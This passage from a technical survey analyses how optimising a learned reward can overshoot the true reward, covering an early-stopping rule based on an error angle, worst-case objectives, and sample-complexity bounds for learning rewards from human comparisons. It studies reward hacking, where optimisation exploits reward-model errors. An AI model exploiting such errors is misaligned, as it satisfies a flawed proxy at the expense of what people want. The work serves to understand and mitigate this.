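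Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Any weights that are positive everywhere still give a valid STARC metric, but a weight of one in a million shrinks a transition's error by a factor of 1,000 in an $L_2$ distance, and the constant may have to grow by the same factor to compensate. Gleave and colleagues' bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles the behaviour of the two optimal policies. But researchers would have to train those policies to know how they behave, and a reward distance was supposed to make that training unnecessary.

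## How an error bound tells an optimiser when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true return can rise and then fall during training, a pattern researchers had already seen in language models. They also derive a rule that stops training before the fall can start, provided the engineer knows that the learned reward is within some angle θ of the true reward. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the engineer's estimate of θ.

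### Why the true return rises and then falls

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a convex solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomise. On each face, the policy never takes a particular action in a particular state, so training reaches a face when it reduces the probability of an action in some state to zero.

Return is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the reward, so the direction that raises a given reward function's return fastest is the same everywhere in the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the optimiser follows *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. Inside the polytope, this path is a straight line along the projected learned reward. If θ is less than 90°, the true return also rises along this line.

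Eventually the path hits a face. The optimiser can't go through it, so it moves along the face in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. The learned return keeps rising, but more slowly, and the new direction may reduce the true return.

The chatbot with three possible responses shows this. The true rewards were 1, 0 and −1, the learned rewards were 0, 1 and −1, and the angle between them was 60°. Training starts from the policy that gives each response a third of the time:

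| Stage | Probabilities of the three responses | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Path reaches a face | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Learned return at its maximum | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first, the quickest way to raise the learned return is to move probability from the third response to the second. The true reward also ranks the second above the third, so both returns rise. Once the third response has zero probability, the learned return can rise further only by moving probability from the first response to the second. This lowers the true return, because the true reward ranks the first response above the second.

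A turn is not always harmful. If the true rewards had been −1, 1 and 0, the angle to the learned reward would still be 60°, but the true return would go from 0 to 1/3 and then to 1. The learned return goes from 0 to 2/3 to 1 in both cases, so the engineer cannot tell them apart by watching it.

The risk that the true reward falls grows as training continues, because the learned return per unit of movement can only stay the same or fall. If a later stretch of the path were steeper than the one before it, a straight line cutting the corner between them would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex, so the optimiser could have taken that line, and steepest ascent would have chosen it. Each turn therefore leaves the path pointing at least as far away from the learned reward as before, with more room for some possible true reward to fall.

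### Deriving the stopping rule

Let $R_1$ be the learned reward and $MR_1$ its projection, and suppose that one step of training moves from policy $A$ to policy $B$. Write $\varphi$ for the angle between this movement and $MR_1$. By the definition of the dot product,

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{J_1(B) - J_1(A)}{\lVert \eta^B - \eta^A\rVert\,\lVert MR_1\rVert}.$$

The true return falls if the movement makes an angle of more than 90° with the projected true reward. The engineer knows only that the true reward is within θ of the learned one. In the worst case, it is tilted directly away from the movement, which makes the angle between them $\varphi + \theta$. Some possible true reward therefore falls exactly when $\varphi + \theta > 90°$, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Substituting the formula for $\cos\varphi$ gives the condition for stopping:

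$$\frac{J_1(B) - J_1(A)}{\lVert \eta^B - \eta^A\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the gain in learned return per unit of movement. The optimiser stops just before the first step where this gain is below the threshold on the right. The engineer can work out every term except θ without knowing the true reward. The formula makes sense only for θ up to 90°, because with a larger angle, whichever way the optimiser moves, some possible true reward falls.

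In the chatbot example, $\lVert MR_1\rVert$ is $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41, and the threshold for θ = 60° is 1.22. Learned return rises by 2/3 over the first stretch, a distance of 0.47. This rate of 1.41 is above the threshold, so training continues. Learned return rises by only 1/3 over the second stretch, which is the same length. This rate of 0.71 is below the threshold, so training stops at the turn, where the true return is 1/3. If the assumed θ were below 30°, the threshold would be below 0.71, so training would run to the end and the true return would drop back to 0.

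Implementations of the rule should use this inequality, which is the one in the theorem. The pseudocode that Karwowski and colleagues published reverses it, and would stop training before the first step in the chatbot example.

The rule guarantees that no step up to the stopping point has lowered the return under any true reward within θ of the learned one. Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path. That claim holds for the chatbot but, unlike the first guarantee, it can fail on a path with several turns. The next step might lower the return under one possible true reward but not under the one where the return is currently lowest, and then training would stop while the worst case was still improving.

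### Optimising the worst case directly

The stopping rule can only choose among policies on one path. Karwowski and colleagues also describe how to find the policy with the best worst case among all policies. Split the occupancy measure into a part $\eta_\parallel$ that points along the projected learned reward and a part $\eta_\perp$ at right angles to it. If all the possible true rewards have the same size, the best worst-case policy is the one that maximises

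$$\lVert\eta_\parallel\rVert - \tan(\theta)\,\lVert\eta_\perp\rVert.$$

The second term is a penalty for sideways movement, which would lower the return under some possible true reward. The penalty per unit of sideways movement is 0.18 at θ = 10° and 1.73 at 60°, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. The objective has no local maxima below its global maximum, so an optimiser that can't improve it any further has found the best policy. In the chatbot example, this is the same policy that the stopping rule chose. No other mix of the three responses guarantees a true return of 1/3 under both true rewards considered above.

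The angle in these formulas weights every state-action pair equally. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses the correlation $r$ between the learned and true rewards on the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as the system's policy before training. It gives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the base policy. The bound weakens as the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures grows.

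Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solved for the exact worst case. Rescale the learned reward so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let $m$ be its average under the new policy. The true return then improves by at least

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2},$$

measured in standard deviations of the true reward and with returns averaged over time steps. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so $r$ and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ are the cosine and sine of an angle that weights each state and action by how often the base policy uses it. The average $m$ is the movement along the learned reward and $\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$ is the movement sideways. This is therefore the same trade-off as before, with different weights. For the chatbot, with the uniform policy as the base, it gives a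 guarantee of 1/3 again.

The weighted version is more practical because experts could judge $r$ on behaviour that engineers have already recorded. But it puts no limit on how low the true reward could be for actions that the base policy never takes, so the guarantee covers only policies that also never take them. In experiments on five environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng got better worst-case returns than the method from *Correlated Proxies*. They still had to choose a value for $r$, so changing the weights does not remove the need to estimate the error.

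### How often the true return fell in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, some with a cliff to avoid, as well as branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten stand-ins for a learned reward, at varying angles from the true one. They then used two training methods to train policies that gradually became less random.

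This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of them, the true return rose and then fell during training. This percentage includes any drop, however small, and large drops were much rarer.

The 19.3% figure comes from rewards whose errors are random mixtures, not from rewards learned from people, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a real system will overoptimise. A reward learned from human judgements may have systematic errors, such as high scores for answers that merely look good. The experiment does show that a drop can occur in a small environment, with a reward that nobody designed to fail. In follow-up tests on random environments, the drop tended to be larger when the angle was larger (a correlation of 0.29), and the number of states had no detectable effect.

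The team then applied the stopping rule with the correct θ, which they could compute because they had both rewards. The true return never dropped. This mostly checks that the mathematical result still holds when steepest ascent is approximated. Exact steepest ascent requires the full geometry of the polytope, which has up to $4^{32}$ corners, or about 18 billion billion, for an environment with only 32 states and 4 actions. The team therefore relied on their two training methods to follow roughly the same path.

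Safety was expensive, however. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The results for one of the two training methods were as follows, and those for the other were similar:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
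| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

Much of this loss comes from the rule's pessimism. It stops the optimiser as soon as the return under a single possible true reward function would fall, even if the return under nearly all the others would keep rising. If the chatbot's true rewards are −1, 1 and 0, for example, stopping at the turn leaves the true return at 1/3 when it could have reached 1.

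Some runs gained from stopping, by as much as 62%, but usually only when the true return would otherwise have dropped a lot. Karwowski and colleagues took the runs where the true return would have dropped and fitted a straight line relating the size of the drop to the reward lost by stopping. On that line, the loss was about 39% when the drop was tiny and zero when the drop was about 21% of the range between the best and worst policies. Individual runs were widely scattered around the line. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the method is best suited to cases where avoiding a drop is essential, and this seems right. An engineer who mainly wanted a high average return in these environments would often have done better by training to the end.

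### The cost of a wrong bound

Training stops once the path has turned more than 90° − θ away from the learned reward. If θ is 10°, the limit is 80°, which the path may never exceed. If θ is 85°, the limit is only 5°.

Overestimating θ forgoes reward but does no other harm. If the true angle is 10° and the engineer assumes 60°, training may stop several turns too early, but no step before then can have lowered the true return. Underestimating θ is worse because it removes this guarantee. Karwowski and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the true return can then fall as far as it would have with no stopping rule at all.

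The true return can also drop abruptly as the assumed angle gets smaller. The chatbot's true angle is 60°. An engineer who assumed 35° would be lucky, because the rule would still stop at the turn, where the true return is 1/3. An engineer who assumed 25° would get a true return of 0, and could not detect the mistake from the learned return during training.

A best guess of the angle is not enough, because an estimate that is as likely to be too low as too high will be below the true angle about half the time. If an engineer's best guess is 40° and it could easily be off by 15°, the engineer needs to use at least 55° in the rule, and the extra margin may reduce the reward achieved.

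The optimiser is a less serious worry. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent. An algorithm that takes a different path may stop at a worse point, but the safety guarantee still holds because the rule checks every step separately.

In a large environment, even the parts of the rule that don't involve the true reward are hard to compute. The engineer has to know how far each step moves the occupancy measure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this from sample runs of the policy, which they say may be resource-intensive and noisy. Calculating the projection $M$ exactly also requires too much computation when there are many states. They designed an approximation that adjusts two potential functions against each other, but did not implement it.

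### Where the bound could come from

The researchers knew θ in the experiments because they had written both rewards. For a reward learned from people, Karwowski and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to estimate θ from "the learning algorithm, the amount of training data, and so on". They add that anyone who can evaluate the true reward, for example through expert judgement, can estimate θ directly, "even in large environments". Even if such a method is impractical at every step of training, it could still be used for an occasional check.

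Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a procedure that alternates between training and improving the learned reward. The optimiser trains until the stopping rule applies, the engineer obtains a better learned reward with a smaller error bound θ, and training resumes. They argue that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward. It would avoid much of the waste from stopping early, because engineers would gather more information only when the remaining uncertainty mattered. But the argument assumes a source that always returns a valid bound and can make it as small as needed, which is most of what an engineer lacks.

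Karwowski and colleagues don't give a procedure for any of these sources in that discussion. They don't say, for instance, how many comparisons would justify a bound of 20°, or how many expert judgements would be needed to check that bound. They refer to the STARC paper by Skalse and colleagues for details, but computing a STARC distance requires values for both the learned and the true reward, so an engineer still needs a substitute for the true one. Other researchers' results make it possible to test each suggestion, starting with what a given amount of training data can guarantee.

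## Theoretical bounds from the amount of comparison data

Karwowski and colleagues suggested estimating the angle θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, researchers can prove how fast the error of a learned reward shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For simple reward functions, these proofs also bound θ, but guaranteeing that θ is at most 20° can take from millions to trillions of comparisons. The proofs only cover error on the kind of responses that people compared, and an optimised policy may produce very different ones.

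### A bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, $r(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, the features are usually the numbers that the pretrained network computes just before its last layer, and there can be thousands of them. Let $\hat w$ be the weights that maximise the likelihood of $n$ comparisons. In its simplest form, the bound states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

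$$\lVert \hat w - w\rVert_{\Sigma} \;\le\; \frac{c}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side, $\lVert \hat w - w\rVert_\Sigma$, is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gaps over all the pairs that people compared. For each comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses. The error in the predicted gap is then $(\hat w - w)\cdot z_i$, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $z_i z_i^\top$. If the two responses in every pair have the same value of some feature, an error of any size in that feature's weight adds nothing to the left side.

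On the right side, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. When $\delta$ is 5%, $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 3, which is negligible compared with thousands of features. The constant $c$ is the same for all problems, but Zhu and colleagues don't give its value. The constant $\kappa$ is the logistic function's lowest slope over the allowed range of reward gaps.

Because people choose partly at random, the log-likelihood doesn't peak exactly at the true weights. It has a slight slope there, proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. A given slope shifts the peak farther when the peak is flatter, so the proof bounds the error by dividing the slope by the curvature, which is at least $\kappa$ in the directions that the data cover. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

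### How many comparisons would guarantee 20°?

If the feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weights have length at most $B$, rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, and two rewards can differ by at most $2LB$. The lowest slope is then

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}}.$$

The published lemma has $LB$ where it should have $2LB$, the value derived in its proof. When the gap is large, people almost always choose the better response, so their choices reveal very little about how much better it is.

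The bound can be converted into an angle. If the true reward is within a distance $E$ of the learned reward, the sine of the angle between them is at most $E$ divided by the size of the learned reward. The sine of 20° is 0.34. Suppose that the learned rewards of compared responses differ by 1 in root-mean-square terms, so $E$ must be at most 0.34. With 4,000 features and $c = 1$, the required numbers of comparisons are:

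| Largest possible reward gap | How often people choose the better response at that gap | $1/\kappa$ | Comparisons needed for 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 3.1 million |
| 4 | 98% | 57 | 110 million |
| 6 | 99.8% | 405 | 5.6 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 17 trillion |

These figures are very pessimistic because the bound applies the lowest possible slope to every comparison. Zhu and colleagues also give a large-sample formula that uses the actual slopes. If every compared pair had a gap of exactly 1, every slope would be 0.197, and the same calculation would give about 170,000 comparisons. That number is realistic, but the formula is a large-$n$ approximation rather than a guarantee, and the actual slopes depend on the true reward.

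The angle in this calculation weights responses by how often they occur in the comparisons, so it is closer to the correlation in Liu, Sun and Zheng's bound than to Karwowski and colleagues' projected angle. An angle of 20° corresponds to a correlation of $r = 0.94$.

Other kinds of data change the constants. When people compare whole runs of $H$ steps, the summed reward can be $H$ times as large, and so can the exponent in $\kappa$. With rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 per step, the summed rewards of two 50-step runs can differ by as much as 10. For demonstrations, Zhu and colleagues analyse a form of inverse reinforcement learning that treats each recorded run as a noisy choice from all possible runs. Their error bound is multiplied by the number of possible runs, which is about a million for ten steps with four actions each. They expect that a better analysis could reduce this factor.

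People can also rank several responses at once. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting the rankings works, but they also prove that fitting each whole ranking directly makes better use of a large dataset.

### From average error to regret

Even a bound with good constants limits only the average error on the data. What this implies for a policy depends on how much more often the policy gives a response than the data contain it. Let $D(y\mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ in the data, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $|\hat r - r|$ over the data, after any constant offset for each prompt has been removed. The *coverage ratio* of a policy $\pi$ is

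$$C_\pi = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{D(y\mid x)}.$$

The predicted return $\hat J(\pi)$ is off by at most the average error on the policy's own responses. The policy gives each response at most $C_\pi$ times as often as it appears in the data, so that average is at most $C_\pi\,\varepsilon$.

Now compare the best policy $\pi^*$ with the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the learned reward. The regret splits into three parts:

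$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle part is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted return. The other two are prediction errors, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi}\big)\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a chatbot gives one bad response with probability 0.001 in the data. This response has a true reward of −1 but a learned reward slightly above 0, an error of about 1. All other responses have a true and learned reward of 0, so the average error is about 0.001. The fully optimised policy always gives the bad response, so its true return is −1 instead of 0, a loss of 1. Its coverage ratio is 1,000, so the bound is about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, almost exactly the actual loss.

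An engineer would have little chance of noticing this problem beforehand. Of 1,000 held-out comparisons with both responses drawn independently from the data, about two would include the bad response. People would prefer the other response 73% of the time, while the learned reward predicts 50%. Two comparisons are too few to detect that difference.

Coverage ratios grow quickly with the length of a text because they multiply from word to word. If an optimised policy makes each of 200 words 5% more likely than in the data, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. An engineer can calculate the ratios for sampled responses without the true reward, using the probabilities from the optimised policy and the model that generated the data. But the bound uses the maximum ratio over all responses, which sampling can miss. It also uses the ratio for the best policy, which is unknown.

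### How pessimism repairs the plain estimate

More comparisons do not necessarily help if they are between the wrong responses. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses to a single prompt, A, B, C and D. People compare A with B in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. Nobody compares D with anything.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward after one unlucky choice |
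|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1 | about 1.4 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

C is better than B, but the person has a 27% chance of preferring B in their single comparison. If they do, no other comparison contradicts it, and the maximum-likelihood fit raises the weight of the first feature as far as the limit on the weights allows. The policy then chooses A and loses 1.0 compared with D. With 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs is only about 0.03, because the misjudged pair is just one of them. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons people make in these proportions.

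Their remedy is pessimism. Instead of using the single best-fitting reward, the algorithm scores each policy by the lowest return that it has under any reward consistent with the data:

$$\hat J_{\text{pess}}(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)\cdot\hat w \;-\; E\,\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\rVert.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, $v$ is the feature vector of a reference response, and $E$ is the right side of the error bound. The last term penalizes features that the comparisons give little information about. With C as the reference, the norm is about 1 for D and about $\sqrt n$ for A. At $n$ = 10,000, the penalty for A is therefore 100 times that for D. As $n$ grows, only the penalty for D disappears, so the algorithm eventually chooses D.

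The reward of D is estimated well even though D appears in none of the comparisons, because D differs from C only in the second feature, and thousands of comparisons between A and B have measured that feature's weight. Coverage here refers to features rather than individual responses.

The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most $2E\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\rVert$. This holds because the policy's true return is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the best policy's pessimistic score. The best policy's pessimistic score is below its true return by at most twice the penalty. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy, not the one the algorithm chooses. This removes the chosen policy's coverage ratio from the regret bound, which is the more dangerous of the two ratios because optimisation selects for overrated responses. Zhu and colleagues also prove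 that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than a constant factor.

An engineer cannot compute this guarantee relative to the best policy, because that policy's features are unknown. But the guarantee also holds relative to any reference policy, such as the current version of the system. By assuming a limit on the weights and a value for $c$, the engineer can calculate, without knowing the true reward, how much worse the new policy could be than the current system. The result will usually be too large to be useful because $\kappa$ is small.

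In simulations with the four responses and up to 500 comparisons, the policy based on the plain estimate kept choosing badly, while the loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero. The exact method cannot be used directly when the reward is a full neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest a rough substitute, which is the penalty most engineers already use to keep a policy close to its starting point.

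### Limiting how far the policy can move

That penalty usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_0$. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that with this penalty the plain estimate is good enough and the algorithm doesn't need separate pessimism. If training maximises the learned reward minus $1/\alpha$ times the KL divergence, the best policy is

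$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\alpha \hat r(x,y)}.$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^\alpha$ times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the comparisons also came from that policy, the coverage ratio is at most $e^\alpha$.

Suppose that a response with a starting probability of 0.001 has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1, and that all other responses correctly get 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is strong and the response's probability rises only to 0.0016. The penalty weakens as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability rises to 0.13 at $\alpha = 10$ and to 0.96 at $\alpha = 20$, where the penalty gives almost no protection.

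For the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value if the number of comparisons is at least

$$\frac{6\,\alpha\, e^{2\alpha+1}\, C \log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

$N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. $C$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the starting policy, and equals 1 if the data came from that policy. The required number of comparisons is proportional to $1/\epsilon$ rather than $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the permitted loss only doubles it. With a million candidates, $\delta$ = 5% and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 200,000 comparisons at $\alpha = 1$ and about 3 billion at $\alpha = 5$.

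An engineer can calculate this number without knowing the true reward, but must assume that the true reward is among the candidates. A million candidates is also very few compared with the number of reward functions a neural network can represent. The guaranteed value includes the KL penalty, so the policy may be near the best under the penalty and still far below what people would ideally want. The theorem therefore shows that a policy kept close to its starting point can exploit the error in the learned reward less, but it doesn't estimate that error.

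### Bounds for neural networks

The linear bound is hard to extend to neural networks because they are not weighted sums of fixed features. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for rewards that vary smoothly with the network's weights, but it contains an extra term that does not shrink as the amount of data grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

The usual alternative bounds how well a class of functions can fit the data by luck. We assign each training pair a random plus or minus sign and find the function in the class whose reward gaps best match those signs. The average match over many random assignments is the *Rademacher complexity* $\mathfrak R_n$. If the class can easily match random signs, a good fit to the real comparisons is weak evidence that the learned function will predict new ones well.

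Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a bound of this kind. When the reward is used only on the kind of data that it was trained on, the expected log-loss of the fitted reward exceeds that of the best reward in the class by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak R_n + \ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison.

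For a linear reward with gaps of at most 10, fitted to 100,000 comparisons, the complexity is at most $10/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or 0.03, and the bound is about 0.21 at $\delta$ = 5%. This is somewhat informative, since guessing at random gives a log-loss of 0.69. But even if the class contains the true reward, an excess loss of 0.21 allows a root-mean-square error of 33 percentage points in the predicted choice probabilities. Converting errors in probability into errors in reward then brings back the exponential factor, because at large gaps a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in reward.

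The bound is worse for large networks. They can often memorise random labels, and then the complexity is close to its maximum of 10 and the bound is above 40, even though no loss can exceed about 10.

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the worst case over the whole class. They measure how far training moved the network from a distribution $P$ over its weights that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. If $Q$ is the distribution after training and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

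$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 100,000 comparisons, the KL divergence has to be below about 2,000. A network with billions of weights is unlikely to meet that limit unless the researcher can describe the trained network very compactly.

Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons is much simpler than using either kind of bound. With 10,000 of them, an engineer can measure the model's accuracy on that kind of data to within about one percentage point, with no assumptions about the network. Theoretical bounds would be more valuable if they covered a policy's responses before anyone had labelled them.

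### Correcting for a changed policy

Ackermann and colleagues' theorem does address a changed policy. It reweights the old comparisons so that they resemble comparisons between responses from the current policy. A pair gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

and the algorithm refits the reward with these weights, without collecting new labels. This can help even with unlimited data. If the network is too simple to represent the true reward everywhere, the reward that fits best on the starting policy's responses may not be the one that fits best on the current policy's.

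However, reweighting multiplies the whole error bound by the largest weight, $W$. If the policy gives some response 1,000 times as often as before, a pair of such responses can have a weight of a million. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of $n$, keeping it at the same level would take $10^{12}$ times as many comparisons. Reweighting also adds no information about responses that are missing from the data.

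Because large weights make the fit unstable, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. The method improved the trained policies, as judged by a larger reward model that stood in for people. In one summarisation test, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% with standard training to 68.6% after one refit. But standard training reached 67.5% with just one other part of the method added, an updated reference point for the KL penalty. Each result comes from a single run, and together they are at most weak evidence that the theorem's correction caused the gain.

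An engineer can calculate the weights from the two policies' probabilities without knowing the true reward. But the theorem bounds only how much worse the fitted reward function is than the best reward function in the class, not how far that best one is from what people want.

### Margin and connectivity

A coverage ratio treats every response as unrelated to every other one, so it overstates the danger for a model that generalises. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure that takes the model class into account. For two candidate rewards $f$ and $g$, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the reward gaps that they assign to a pair of responses. The *connectivity* between training pairs $P$ and test pairs $Q$ is, in its general form,

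$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb E_P\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_Q\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

If the connectivity $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is close to zero, there are two candidate rewards that agree closely on the training pairs but differ greatly on the test pairs, and the data may not be enough to tell which is right. The mean squared error on the test pairs is at most $1/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ times the error on the training pairs. This factor is never larger than the coverage ratio between the two sets of pairs, and it can be much smaller for a simple model class. In the example with responses A to D, connectivity to a test that covers all four falls in proportion to $1/n$, so additional comparisons don't help.

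The effect of the remaining error depends on the *margin*, the true reward gap between two responses. The learned reward can misorder a pair only if its error on the gap is at least as large as the gap. For any threshold $k$, the share of correctly ordered test pairs is therefore at least the share with margins above $k$, minus the mean squared error on the gap divided by $k^2$.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on four real datasets. They took 10,000 comparisons from each, fitted a linear reward on features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested that reward on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of responses to instructions. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety more, and SHP comes from votes on Reddit.

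| Training data | Margin of the learned reward | Connectivity | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.000085 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.0015 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gave higher accuracy than both safety datasets, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback gave the highest accuracy, with the largest margin and the second-highest connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish much more than this, and the theory doesn't explain why PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF even though its margin and connectivity are both lower. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, relabelled the test set, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. In earlier tests on synthetic data, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy,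 but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

Connectivity is the most practical quantity in this line of work because an engineer can compute it from the responses, without the true reward or labels on the test pairs. It is better suited to comparing datasets than to bounding an error. Even when UltraFeedback is tested on itself, a connectivity of 0.0009 means that the squared error on the test pairs could be about 1,100 times that on the training pairs. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the factor is almost 12,000. The theorem also requires the margins of the true reward, but the table gives those of the learned reward, and Pukdee and colleagues say that it is unclear how to measure the true margins in practice. The learned margins suggest that the linear bound could guarantee little for real reward models, since $1/\kappa$ is at least 49,000 if gaps of 10.8 are possible.

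### Collecting better comparisons

Engineers can influence both quantities when they collect data. A common method is to generate $N$ responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with another response from the same set. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses this method.

A larger $N$ widens the margins. In a simplified version where the rejected response is an independent random draw and no single response is common, the learned gap between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 50th is about $(N-1)\ln(0.9/0.5)$, which is 0.6 for $N = 2$ and 8.8 for $N = 16$. But when $N$ is large, nearly all comparisons involve one of the very best responses, so the data contain little information about how mediocre responses compare with each other, and connectivity falls.

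On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with $N = 2$, but required twice as many generated responses. On synthetic data with more than 100,000 comparisons, $N = 2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N = 8$, but a small $N$ showed no such advantage on the UltraFeedback prompts. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when they are plentiful.

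The theorems behind this advice contain unspecified constants and the quality percentiles of responses under the true reward, so an engineer can't use them to compute the error. In the simplified version, the learned reward puts all responses in the right order if there is enough data, but the gaps between their learned rewards depend only on their percentiles. Suppose three equally common responses have true rewards of 1.9, −0.9 and −1. With $N = 2$, the learned reward converges to gaps of 0.5 between the first two and 1.1 between the last two, although the true gaps are 2.8 and 0.1. A fully optimised policy would still choose the best response, but the angle between the learned and true rewards would stay at about 40° however many comparisons the engineer collected.

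## What the learning algorithm's assumptions leave undetermined

Karwowski and colleagues also suggested estimating the angle θ from the learning algorithm. Every algorithm relies on an assumption about how a person's reward relates to the data, and that assumption determines which rewards would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. An engineer can therefore work out part of the error before collecting any data. For several common algorithms, this part is zero if the assumption is exactly right, but it can be very large if the assumption is slightly wrong.

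### The width of the compatible set

A *behavioural model* $f$ turns a reward $R$ into the policy that a person with that reward would follow. With unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm knows the person's policy $\pi$ exactly. The *compatible set* contains every reward that would have produced it:

$$\mathcal C(\pi) = \{R : f(R) = \pi\}.$$

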